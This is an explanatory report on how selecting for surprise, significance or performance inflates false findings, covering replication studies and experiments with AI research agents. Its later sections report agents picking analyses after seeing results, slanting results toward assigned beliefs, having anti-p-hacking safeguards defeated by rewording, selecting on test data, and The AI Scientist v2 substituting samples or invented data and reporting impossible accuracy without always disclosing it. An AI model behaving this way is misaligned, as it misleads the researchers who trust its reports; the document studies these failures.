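The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better than surprise did. In the 2015 project, the correlation between the original p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) and successful replication was −0.327. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) combined 131 replications from four projects and found a correlation of similar magnitude, 0.38. This fits Bayes' theorem, since strong evidence can make up for a low prior probability.

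SCORE could provide a better test of surprise, but nobody seems to have published one. Tyner and colleagues did not look for features that predict replication. Abatayo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared SCORE's measures of repeatability with other signs of credibility and found mostly tiny correlations, with a median size of 0.08, but they do not mention surprise in their summary. A test could draw on *repliCATS-SCORE*, a public dataset of people's judgements of 4,000 published claims, including their written reasoning, which other researchers can use to study how plausible the claims seemed. With 164 papers, a correlation of −0.24 would have a 95% range of about −0.38 to −0.09, which is still wide but would settle whether the 2015 result was a fluke.

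### Are unreliable papers more popular?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used citations to measure how interesting a paper was. They studied 80 papers from three replication projects: 41 from the 2015 psychology project, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, a typical paper in one of the three psychology journals received three to six citations a year.

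The gap hardly changed after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 later citations of papers that had failed to replicate, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. The share was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Reviewers could have recognized that the evidence was weaker, since experts who bet on the replications in advance had less confidence in the papers with more citations. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say their data cannot show what caused the pattern.

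Other evidence contradicts parts of this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that in psychology alone the citation gap is small and not significant, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) also found that citations do not predict replicability in that field. Psychologists do respond somewhat to failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. Citations to these papers fell by an average of 14% over the 14 years after the failure became public, and the decline grew with time.

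The citation gap is also weak evidence that surprising findings are more likely to be wrong. Papers can be cited because they are useful, fashionable or early, as well as surprising. Half of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample comes from the 2015 project, so the two findings are not independent. They also mention work that searched papers for words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected", which did not help to predict replication. Authors may call a result unexpected because it is, or to promote it.

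### Berkson's effect

All these correlations come from published papers, and publication itself can create a correlation. Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, described the problem in 1946 using hospital patients. Suppose two diseases are unrelated in the population, and either can put someone in hospital. A patient who does not have one of them is more likely to have the other, because something must have brought them in, so the diseases appear negatively correlated among patients.

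Journals can do the same if they accept papers that are either striking or solid. Suppose they receive 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are striking. Half of the striking papers and half of the others are solid, meaning that their findings would replicate, so the two qualities are unrelated among submissions. The journals accept 60% of papers with both qualities, 30% of those with only one and 5% of those with neither.

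| Type of paper | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Striking and solid | 100 | 60 |
| Striking only | 100 | 30 |
| Solid only | 400 | 120 |
| Neither | 400 | 20 |

Among the accepted papers, 60 of the 90 striking ones are solid (67%), compared with 120 of the 140 others (86%). The correlation between being striking and being solid was zero among submissions but is about −0.23 among accepted papers, close to the one in the 2015 project. Ordinary editorial choices alone could therefore produce a correlation of that size, though the acceptance rates here are invented and are not evidence that this happened in psychology.

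The effect arises because editors let one quality make up for the lack of the other. In the table, being striking doubles a solid paper's chance of acceptance but multiplies a weak paper's chance by six. If it doubled the chance for both, the accepted papers would show no correlation between the two qualities. If editors demanded much stronger evidence for striking claims, striking papers could end up more reliable than the rest, and publication would hide a real link between surprise and error.

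A reader can therefore use the 2015 correlation as a warning about surprising papers in psychology journals, whatever its cause. It is much weaker evidence that surprising hypotheses are more likely to be false. If the whole correlation came from editors' choices, changing what editors accept would help, but researchers would not make their own work more reliable by avoiding surprising hypotheses. One way to separate the explanations is to study submissions as well as publications, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not do because they had no data on rejected papers. Another is to study registered reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone has collected the data, so a striking result cannot influence the decision.

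### Online experiments

Two fields that test ideas in bulk come closer to showing results before selection. (Genetics is a third, and it dealt with its false positives by adopting a far stricter statistical threshold.) In one, companies such as Microsoft and Netflix run thousands of experiments, randomly showing users different versions of a product. They record the failures as well as the successes, so they can count how often a new idea works.

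Analysts in this field often cite Twyman's law, named after the British media researcher Tony Twyman. It holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. For example, if most successful changes to a website raise sales by less than 1%, an analyst who sees a 20% gain in a test should first check whether the software counted some purchases twice.

In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) calculated what they call the false-positive risk, the share of statistically significant improvements that are false. They used success rates that companies reported and assumed 80% power. They counted only improvements, so a useless change passes one time in 40.

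| Company or product | Ideas that succeed | False-positive risk |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

With the same test and threshold, a positive result is four times as likely to be false at Airbnb as at Microsoft, only because fewer ideas work at Airbnb. These figures may be slightly too low, since they are calculated as if every reported success were real. If 8% of ideas pass the test and some of those are flukes, only about 7% really work, and the false-positive risk rises to about 29%.

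Unlike the correlation in psychology, this calculation does not depend on what journals chose to publish. But it only infers the false share from the success rate and power, and nobody reran all the winning tests to count the flukes. It also compares products with different success rates, rather than surprising and unsurprising ideas within one product. Companies can easily check their winners, however. A second test with the same power and threshold would cut the false share at Airbnb from 26% to about 1%.

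### Stock-return predictors

Finance researchers have published hundreds of predictors of stock returns, such as a company's size or how its shares performed over the past year. To test a predictor, they sort stocks by it and calculate how much an investor would have earned by buying those at one end of the list and betting against those at the other. New market data arrive every month, so anyone can check later whether the predictor still works.

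McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns were 26% lower than in the original data after that data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. Investors could not yet have read the original papers during the earlier period, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on how much searching through data had exaggerated the returns. They attribute the further drop mainly to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices and shrank the profit.

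The decline after publication was larger for predictors with higher original returns. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but so would investors trading more heavily on the predictors with the highest published returns. Either way, an exaggeration of at most 26% is small compared with SCORE, where the median correlation fell by more than half.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached an even more favourable conclusion. They studied 153 predictors with a model that shrinks each estimate towards zero and towards the estimates for similar predictors. About 82% replicated, and most also worked in new data from 93 countries. The large number of predictors strengthened the evidence, because many of them measured related things and agreed with one another. Testing more hypotheses helps here because researchers can use all the results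 to estimate how far to shrink the unusual ones. This works only if they keep the weak results in the set. Otherwise, the model will overestimate the typical effect and shrink the estimates too little.

### From human research to AI output

The mechanism should carry over to research agents, but the numbers should not. SCORE's 55% reflects the sample sizes, topics and publishing habits of the social sciences between 2009 and 2018. An agent working on the hospital's 20,000 patients would face much less random noise than a psychologist with 206 participants. If the true correlation between two measures were 0.10, practically every test on all the patients would detect it, and selecting for significance would barely inflate the estimates. In a subgroup of 80 patients with a rare disease, the average significant estimate would be 0.27, as in a small human study. An agent that searches through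 small subgroups would therefore get inflated significant estimates even from a large database.

Selection may also be much harsher. The journal editors in the example kept 23% of submissions, whereas a researcher who reads the top ten of 1,000 results keeps 1%. The proportion of true hypotheses is harder to compare. Professionals who know their own product well see 8% to 33% of their ideas succeed, and until someone measures the rate for an agent proposing ideas in bulk, there is no obvious reason to assume it is higher.

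Berkson's effect could also appear in AI output. If a tool ranks an agent's findings by a combined score for surprise and strength of evidence, surprising findings can reach the top with weaker evidence than the others there. Someone who checked only the top findings would see a link between surprise and error even if the agent's full results contained none. Unlike a journal, an agent can keep a record of everything it tried, so a researcher could check a random sample from the whole record and compare it with the top findings.

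The supply of new data is the hardest part to carry over to a hospital. Websites get new visitors and stock markets produce new prices, but a hospital has only one set of past patients. In SCORE, replications that used existing data from another source succeeded for 51% of papers, about the same as the 48% for those that collected new data. So a second hospital's records might provide a fair test of many of the agent's findings without a new study.

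## Do AI agents report more false findings when they search for results?

Experiments show that AI agents report more false findings when they search for results, though the increase depends on how much freedom they have. Researchers prepare data with no effect in it, let an agent search, and count how often it reports one. They know any effect the agent reports is false, whereas a psychologist cannot know in advance which hypotheses are false. They can also log every analysis the agent tries, which human researchers rarely do for their own work.

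### Searching where there is nothing to find

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* provides the cleanest test. It used real records of Amazon books, classified advertisements, beer reviewers and Formula 1 drivers, and randomly assigned each book, advertisement, reviewer or driver to a treated or control group. The treatment did nothing, so any difference between the groups was due to chance.

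Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments, 60 from each database. In each round, a model proposed which facts about the past to adjust for, such as how many reviews a book had received in the previous 90 days. Such adjustments reduce noise but cannot systematically raise or lower the estimate, because chance decided which books were in which group. The model then received the estimate, its confidence interval and its p-value, and tried another analysis. After ten rounds it chose one analysis to report. The researchers had told it that a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant at the usual threshold of 1 in 20.

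| How the model worked | False positives |
|---|---|
| Searched the complete data for ten rounds, then chose what to report | 11.1% |
| Reported its first analysis, chosen before it saw any results | 7.5% |
| Received the data in ten batches and fixed the analysis of each batch before seeing it | 6.8% |

Searching produced about 50% more false positives than reporting the first analysis, and the increase appeared in every model. Across models, the false positive rate ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% when they searched and from 5.4% to 7.9% when they fixed each analysis in advance. With 240 experiments per model, the differences between models could easily be due to chance, so they do not show that one model searches more carefully than another.

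The false positives came from choosing among the analyses after seeing the results, not from the analyses themselves. The researchers took the analyses that the models had fixed in advance, ran them all on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

The rate for first analyses should be 5%, because the model has no results to select from yet. The observed 7.5% may be luck. The models seem to have shared the same 240 random assignments. On average, 12 of those would look significant by chance, and 18 (7.5%) or more would do so roughly one time in 17. In a larger check with 2,000 fresh assignments, the confidence intervals from analyses fixed in advance missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as they should. If luck is the explanation, the comparison between the three rates is more trustworthy than any one of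 them, since all three ways of working were tested on the same experiments.

Even 11.1% is low for ten attempts, because ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. But the models' ten analyses were variations on one comparison in one dataset, and they mostly gave similar answers. The whole search therefore produced a false positive about as often as two independent tests would.

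Most agents have more freedom than these models, which could choose only what to adjust for and could not change the outcome, drop awkward cases or look at subgroups. The researchers give the example of a migraine drug that shows no benefit overall, whose analyst then divides the patients by age and sex until one group shows a significant effect. Separate groups contain different patients, so the tests are independent, and an analyst who tried ten such groups would have the full 40% chance of a false finding.

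### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, and could vary the outcome, the sample, the period, the statistical method and the control variables. The agents worked on four questions that have divided human researchers: whether immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

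For each question, Miao and colleagues gave 20 agents one belief and 20 agents the opposing one. On immigration and coffee, the two sides disagreed about the direction of the effect. On social media and gut bacteria, one side believed in an effect and the other doubted it. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same data. The researchers gave them all the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and asked none of them for a particular result.

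The AI agents still reached different conclusions on all four questions, in line with their assigned beliefs. Their immigration results can be compared with those of humans, because 42 research teams had already analysed the same international survey. Both the teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. Those of the AI agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

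The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results drifted steadily apart in later rounds, when they could look back at everything they had tried. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself over time. Either response is reasonable on its own, but an agent that looks for problems only in results that contradict its belief will end up with mostly results that support that belief.

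The agents' choice of immigration measure shows this drift. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while using the number of recent arrivals raised the odds of a positive result about fivefold. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Across the other choices too, these agents favoured options that tended to give more positive results (a rank correlation of 0.72).

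The gap grew again when the agents chose which analysis to report. On every question, the reported analysis fitted the agent's belief better than the average analysis from its last round. Exploration and final choice both contributed substantially to the bias, so a rule that governed only the final choice would have left much of it in place.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which left only chance patterns linking immigration to attitudes. The agents' results still differed by 0.8 percentage points in the direction of their beliefs. That is 40% of the gap on the real data, and all of it came from the agents' choices. The gap was larger on the real data perhaps because countries with many immigrants also differ in other ways, so reasonable analyses give different answers. The 0.8 points is a difference between averages, not a false-positive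 rate, so it can't be compared with the 11.1%.

The agents' results also looked far more certain than the human teams' results. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it measures how strongly the data seem to support an effect. The average z-statistic differed between the two beliefs by 5.7 for AI agents and by only 0.6 for human teams. Filtering the reports by statistical significance would have kept many of the slanted ones.

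Two features of the design probably made the bias stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The agents had to fit 100 models, and the prompts asked them to approach the analysis from the perspective of a stated belief, trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and recall that perspective at the start of each round. However, the result does not depend on one product, since OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced similar gaps on the immigration question. A gap also remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance.

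### Reviewers saw little wrong

Most of the agents' reports looked sound. Miao and colleagues first had an AI agent repair statistical errors in each reported analysis. A different AI system then judged from a summary whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. This system passed 137 of 160 analyses, or 86%. Experts with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses by the same standard, with three experts per analysis, and a majority passed 31, or 78%.

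With only 40 analyses, the expert figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, so it does not show that the experts were stricter than the AI. The experts often disagreed with one another, and an individual expert passed 69% of analyses on average, so it would be too strong to call 78% of the reports faultless. But careless work by one side cannot explain the gaps described above, because they all come from reports that the AI reviewer had passed, and it passed the two sides at similar rates.

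The reviewers could not see the selection because they read about only one analysis, not the 99 the agent had set aside. To address this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among all the analyses that could reasonably have been run.

### Do agents refuse to p-hack?

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one as if it had been the plan. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether two widely used coding agents would do this. According to a summary by Miao and colleagues, ordinary instructions moved the agents' estimates only modestly, even when worded to favour one direction, but explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* reports that the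 agents have safeguards against searching for significant results, but that simply rewording the request defeats them.

This seems to conflict with the persona experiment, in which a stated belief was enough. The length of the search may explain the difference. A slight preference for welcome results has few chances to affect a single analysis, but it can affect every step of a search through 100 models. Consistent with this, the gap in the persona experiment was close to zero in the first round.

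Such safeguards also address only part of the problem. In the experiments with no effect, nobody asked for p-hacking, yet a model could reach 11.1% by trying several adjustments and reporting the one that seemed best, which looks like diligent work. An agent that refuses every improper request will still produce extra false positives if its user lets it see the results before it settles on an analysis.

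When AI agents aren't searching for results, their estimates may vary less than those of human researchers. *AI "Errors"* (O'Donovan, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Huang, Menkveld and Yu had an AI agent test six hypotheses about the trading of European stock-index futures. 164 human teams had already tested them on the same data. Repeated runs of the agent usually produced a narrower spread of estimates than the teams did, partly because the agent tried fewer kinds of analysis. For example, it rarely removed outliers and strongly favoured one type of regression.

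O'Donovan points out that some of the narrowness comes from the comparison itself, since many runs of one model will naturally differ less than many people. The narrowness still suggests that someone who runs an agent once and accepts the answer has fewer chances to pick a lucky result than someone choosing among human teams. But agreement among the runs is weak evidence that they are right, because runs of one model share many errors.

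### Choosing by performance

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If they instead choose the version with the highest test score, the winner's curse inflates that score.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether automated research systems make this mistake. They used Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. They named the failure "post-hoc selection bias", though the term is "positive result bias" in the abstract of their NeurIPS conference version. The first name is more accurate because the experiment measured how the systems chose between results.

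Both systems worked on an invented task, learning a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes. For each system, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and picked five attempts from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the system's own selection step on both versions ten times per project, which gave 200 choices for each version.

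| System | Attempt chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

When the test scores were reversed, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that attempt about half the time. Reversing the scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them.

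The reversed scores are artificial, so these figures show that the systems used the test data but not how much their papers exaggerate their results. The amount of exaggeration depends largely on the size of the test set. Suppose a system picks the best of five equally good programs, each of which is right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently. The winning score would be about half a percentage point too high on a test set of 10,000 items, the size Luo and colleagues used, and nearly five points too high on a set of 100.

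Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that made one look worse. Neither system consistently reported the better-looking measure, and Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed them. But The AI Scientist v2 did lean towards easy tests when it was given the best existing score on each dataset. The easiest datasets then made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% without those scores.

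These systems ran on models that are now old, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval showed in October 2026 that newer agents still behave the same way.

### The most striking scores were wrong

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues is more relevant to surprise, although they designed it to catch systems that train on test data. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set without telling the system. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and no program could score much higher without using the test answers.

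The AI Scientist v2 carried out 20 projects under these conditions, and five reported an accuracy above the ceiling. Three of the five reported 100%, one reported 97.5%, and one reported 80.3% where the ceiling was 80%. Luo and colleagues found that in these five projects the system had worked on a sample or made up new data instead of using the full dataset as instructed. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

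A quarter of the 20 projects had this fault, but anyone who picked the five with the highest reported accuracy would have picked only faulty ones.

This is a small example, and Luo and colleagues may have checked the projects that scored above the ceiling more closely, in which case some of the other 15 may contain faults that nobody noticed. Agent Laboratory also carried out 20 projects, and two had the same kind of fault. One scored 71%, just above its ceiling of 70%, but the other scored an unremarkable 66%. Errors do not always produce striking results, but selecting for striking results favors the errors that do.

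Detecting such faults takes more than the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether papers involved post-hoc selection, which half of them did. The model was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, barely above chance, and 70% of the time when it also had the AI research system's logs and code. A stronger model would probably do better with the logs, but no reader can discover a discarded attempt from a paper that leaves it out.

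### Predictive accuracy compared with statistical testing

A false hypothesis can still score well on properly held-out examples. Several tools that generate hypotheses from text accept a hypothesis if it predicts such examples well. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) compared such tools with their own system, ExperiGen, in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. In ExperiGen, one agent proposes a hypothesis and another tests it statistically, controlling for other explanations. The two agents may refine the hypothesis over several rounds, and it has to pass a stricter threshold when more rounds are allowed.

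Data scientists then checked the accepted hypotheses by hand and judged 20% to 25% of the earlier tools' hypotheses false, compared with fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's. ExperiGen also found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses, so its lower error rate did not come simply from accepting fewer hypotheses.

One false hypothesis concerned speeches in the US Congress. The earlier tools produced the hypothesis that the words "I ask unanimous consent" mark a speaker as a Republican, and its predictions were accurate. But the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so the pattern reverses in other sessions. Testing the hypothesis on more speeches from the same mix of sessions would only have confirmed it, because they have the same imbalance. New data can expose a chance result, but exposing a confounded one (where a third factor explains the link) requires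 data from different circumstances.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of statistical testing, because some of ExperiGen's advantage may come from revising its hypotheses after each result, which the earlier tools do not do. Its stricter threshold accounts for repeated attempts to refine one idea but not for the number of separate ideas it tests. If it started from 100 false ideas, up to five would still pass on average.

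Hypotheses can pass stricter testing and still be novel. Professors reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about what makes an argument persuasive online and rated 88% as moderately or strongly novel. In a live test with a large consumer brand, a change based on the system's hypotheses came with a 344% increase in sign-ups. An increase that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times, but by Twyman's law, such a striking figure may still come from a mistake in the data or analysis.

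### None of these agents were looking for surprise

These experiments selected results for significance, preferred conclusions or performance, but not for surprise. They support one part of the argument about surprise, which is that AI agents produce false findings when they search for results and then choose among them, even if nobody fabricates anything or asks for a particular answer. They do not show that surprise is a worse criterion than the others. A direct test would give agents a mix of real and absent effects, then compare the error rate among their most surprising findings with that among randomly drawn findings.

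The criteria sometimes overlap. For someone who expects a treatment to do nothing, the most significant result is also among the most surprising, so choosing it in the experiments with no effect comes close to selecting for surprise. The five projects' results above the accuracy ceiling would also surprise a reader who knows where the ceiling is.

The persona experiment is different because its agents favoured what they already believed, which is nearly the opposite of seeking surprise. But their reports could still surprise readers who believed otherwise. A reader who is sure that immigration erodes support for welfare would be surprised by the pro-immigration agents' reports, and a reader who is sure of the reverse would be surprised by the others. If both picked the most surprising report from the pool, each would probably choose one that an agent had slanted, and most of the slanted reports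 had passed review.

Searching for significant results also makes selecting for surprise more harmful. In the earlier example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, the agent had a false-positive rate of 5%. If it instead searched each dataset as the eleven models did, and the rate rose to 11.1%, the false share would rise from 6% to 12% among expected findings and from 54% to 72% among surprising ones. Even if the search also let the agent detect every true effect, 68% of the surprising findings would be false.

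## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for surprise itself?

AutoDiscovery is the best case to study because it uses surprise as the reward that guides its search. A user uploads a dataset without asking a question, and the program proposes hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Ai2, which has offered it as a public tool since February 2026, describes the unexpected results it looks for as those "most likely to represent genuine discoveries rather than obvious patterns", but by the argument so far they are also the most likely to be mistakes.

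### How the program measures surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents. One proposes an experiment, and another states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. A third writes Python code to run the experiment, with up to six attempts to get it working. Others interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.

To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the program prompts the model 30 times to answer whether the hypothesis is true or false, then shows it the result and prompts it another 30 times. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

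The program turns these answers into two Beta distributions, which are curves showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. It starts as if it had already heard one "true" and one "false". If k of the n answers before the result are "true", and m of the n answers after it, the means of the two curves are:

mean before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

mean after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

Suppose two of the model's ten answers are "true" before the result, and nine of ten are "true" after it. The mean rises from 3/12 (0.25) to 12/22 (0.55). It stays below 0.9 because the earlier answers still count as much as the later ones.

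In the original version, the program counts a surprise whenever the mean crosses 0.5 in either direction. The reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0 |

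The fourth hypothesis produces a larger change in belief than the third, but only the third earns a reward. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the size of the change. That fixes the inconsistency, but the largest rewards now go to results that overturn the model's firmest expectations.

The program uses the rewards to decide what to test next. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, is common in programs that play board games. Each hypothesis can lead to several new ones, which form a branch, and the program gives every branch a score:

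score = (surprises in the branch / hypotheses tested in the branch) + exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for branches the program has rarely tried, so it does not spend the whole run on one early success. The program repeatedly picks the branch with the highest score, shows the model the earlier results in that branch and asks it for a new experiment.

### A chance result earns the same reward

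The reward depends only on how the model answers before and after reading the output. Suppose the hospital's agent reports that patients born in March have stronger bones, with a p-value of 0.03. The output could be the same whether the effect is real or the March patients in the sample had stronger bones by chance. In both cases the model would give the same answers, so the program would give the same reward.

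In the earlier example of 500 surprising hypotheses, the agent got significant results for 20 true ones and about 24 false ones. If every significant result moved the model's belief across 0.5, 54% of the rewards would go to false findings.

The tree search can then multiply the errors. Suppose two branches contain ten hypotheses each, and each branch has produced two real surprises. If one branch has also produced two flukes, it scores 0.4 plus the bonus, while the other scores 0.2 plus the same bonus. The program expands the branch with the flukes. Its next hypotheses may be about women born in March or people over 60 born in March. These patients come from the same records, so the original fluke can show up again and lead to more rewards.

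Bugs can spread in the same way. The instructions encourage the model to build new variables from existing ones. If it builds a sleep score that counts missing answers as zero hours, later hypotheses in the branch may reuse the score and produce more surprises.

Counting the earlier answers gives some protection because it works like shrinkage. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the model would take its earlier answers into account without this step. GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan started at 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, its belief fell to 0.51, as if the earlier belief carried no weight. Combining the answers from before and after gave 0.74.

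But proper shrinkage depends on how noisy the data are, and this method gives the later answers the same weight whether they concern 80 patients or 20,000. Since February 2026, a setting has let users change that weight, but the weight does not adjust automatically to each result. The program therefore relies on the model's answers being more cautious when a result comes from a small sample.

### What the evaluation measured

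Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, such as always following the most rewarding branch, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. Every method used the same model and the same reward, so the comparison is good evidence that its tree search finds more results that the reward counts as surprising. The higher score is not evidence that the extra findings are true, because a method that found more flukes would also have scored higher.

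When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, tree search no longer did better than following the most rewarding branch.

In a separate study, people also found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct opinion of whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%. It was 15% when the model rated whether hypotheses were interesting, and 21% when it rated whether they were useful. So changes in a model's answers seem to track human surprise far better than its direct opinions do.

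Agarwal and colleagues recruited the people they call domain experts through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. All had at least a master's degree in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, but many of the datasets concern economics or human behaviour. Participants typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They reported whether they believed it and whether it was interesting or useful, but were not asked to check the analysis. If a bug made AutoDiscovery report that smoking lengthens life, nearly everyone would agree that this was surprising.

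Two of the researchers also checked 175 experiments from one run on a dataset about body weight. They judged that 98.6% were suitable tests of their hypotheses and that the code followed the plan in 98.0%. This suggests that the agents rarely made obvious mistakes on that dataset, but a suitable test with correct code can still produce a false positive by chance.

Even a 2% fault rate could matter if the faults tend to produce surprises. In the hospital example, 2% of all results were wrong, but 60% of the top ten were. Agarwal and colleagues do not report a separate fault rate for the surprising experiments, which users will look at first.

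Their main example of a surprise shows how much can depend on the choice of analysis. In an overview of the method, Agarwal and colleagues use the hypothesis that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the property damage it causes, and label it *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020. The documentation of mverse, a software package for running many analyses of the same data, links the hurricane dataset to two papers. One, from 2014, claimed that hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The other, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), appeared in the journal named in the label. It tested three published findings, from the hurricane study and a study of racial discrimination, under many reasonable choices of analysis. One finding was robust, one weak and one not robust at all. AutoDiscovery bases its reward on a single experiment for each hypothesis, so the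 reward would be the same even if a different choice of analysis reversed the result.

### Five hundred tests on one dataset

Agarwal and colleagues do not describe correcting for the number of hypotheses in a run or checking surprises on held-out data. One output in their appendix seems to adjust its p-values for the few tests inside that experiment, but not for the other hypotheses the program tested. They also report no run on shuffled data, which would show how many surprises the search finds when the data contain no real relationships.

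The model that judges each hypothesis would need a count of the others the program tested, because a p-value that is impressive from a single test may be unremarkable as the lowest of 500.

The agents' instructions also make false positives more likely. They call for "creative and interesting" experiments, encourage complex statistical models and suggest looking at subsets of the data. As in the migraine example, each subgroup is another opportunity for a pattern to appear by chance. The program can use only the dataset it was given, so it cannot collect new data to check a doubtful result.

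Agarwal and colleagues also tried searching without language-model agents. This version ran simple tests, such as correlations, on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes. After a language model translated the results into hypotheses and removed duplicates, an average of 109 surprises remained. So a program can find many surprises just by running many tests.

AutoDiscovery can still be a useful source of ideas. Users can open any result to read its code and statistics, and Ai2 says that other people independently verified several social science findings before they appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the program sometimes invents variables that are not in the data, which could lead to spurious findings without human oversight. The danger is that users will believe a result because it has a high surprise score, when that score is a reason to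 check it.

### When the surprise is a missing effect

The surprises were more often hypotheses that the model first rated likely and then rejected than ones it rated unlikely and then accepted. Ai2 notes that such rejections can be especially valuable when they contradict accepted wisdom. But a test with too little statistical power can miss a real effect.

Suppose the model predicts 500 effects, and 450 of them are real. With 80% power, the tests miss 90 real effects and correctly find no effect in about 48 of the other 50 cases. If the model rejects every hypothesis without a significant result, about two thirds of its surprising rejections are wrong. With 20% power, the tests miss 360 real effects, and 88% of the rejections are wrong.

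Too little data can therefore produce a series of results that seem to challenge accepted wisdom. Tests on small subgroups make this more likely because they have less statistical power. These errors are false negatives, so people who worry only about false positives overlook them, and a stricter significance threshold would make them more common.

One of the outputs that Agarwal and colleagues print shows that failing to find an effect can be weak evidence that none exists. The program used data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between the progression of Alzheimer's disease in the brain and scores on a 30-point cognitive test. The p-value was 0.98, which gave no evidence of a change, but the confidence interval was so wide that four extra years of education could change the effect of three stages of the disease by about four points in either direction. The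 software also warned that the variables might overlap too much to separate their effects.

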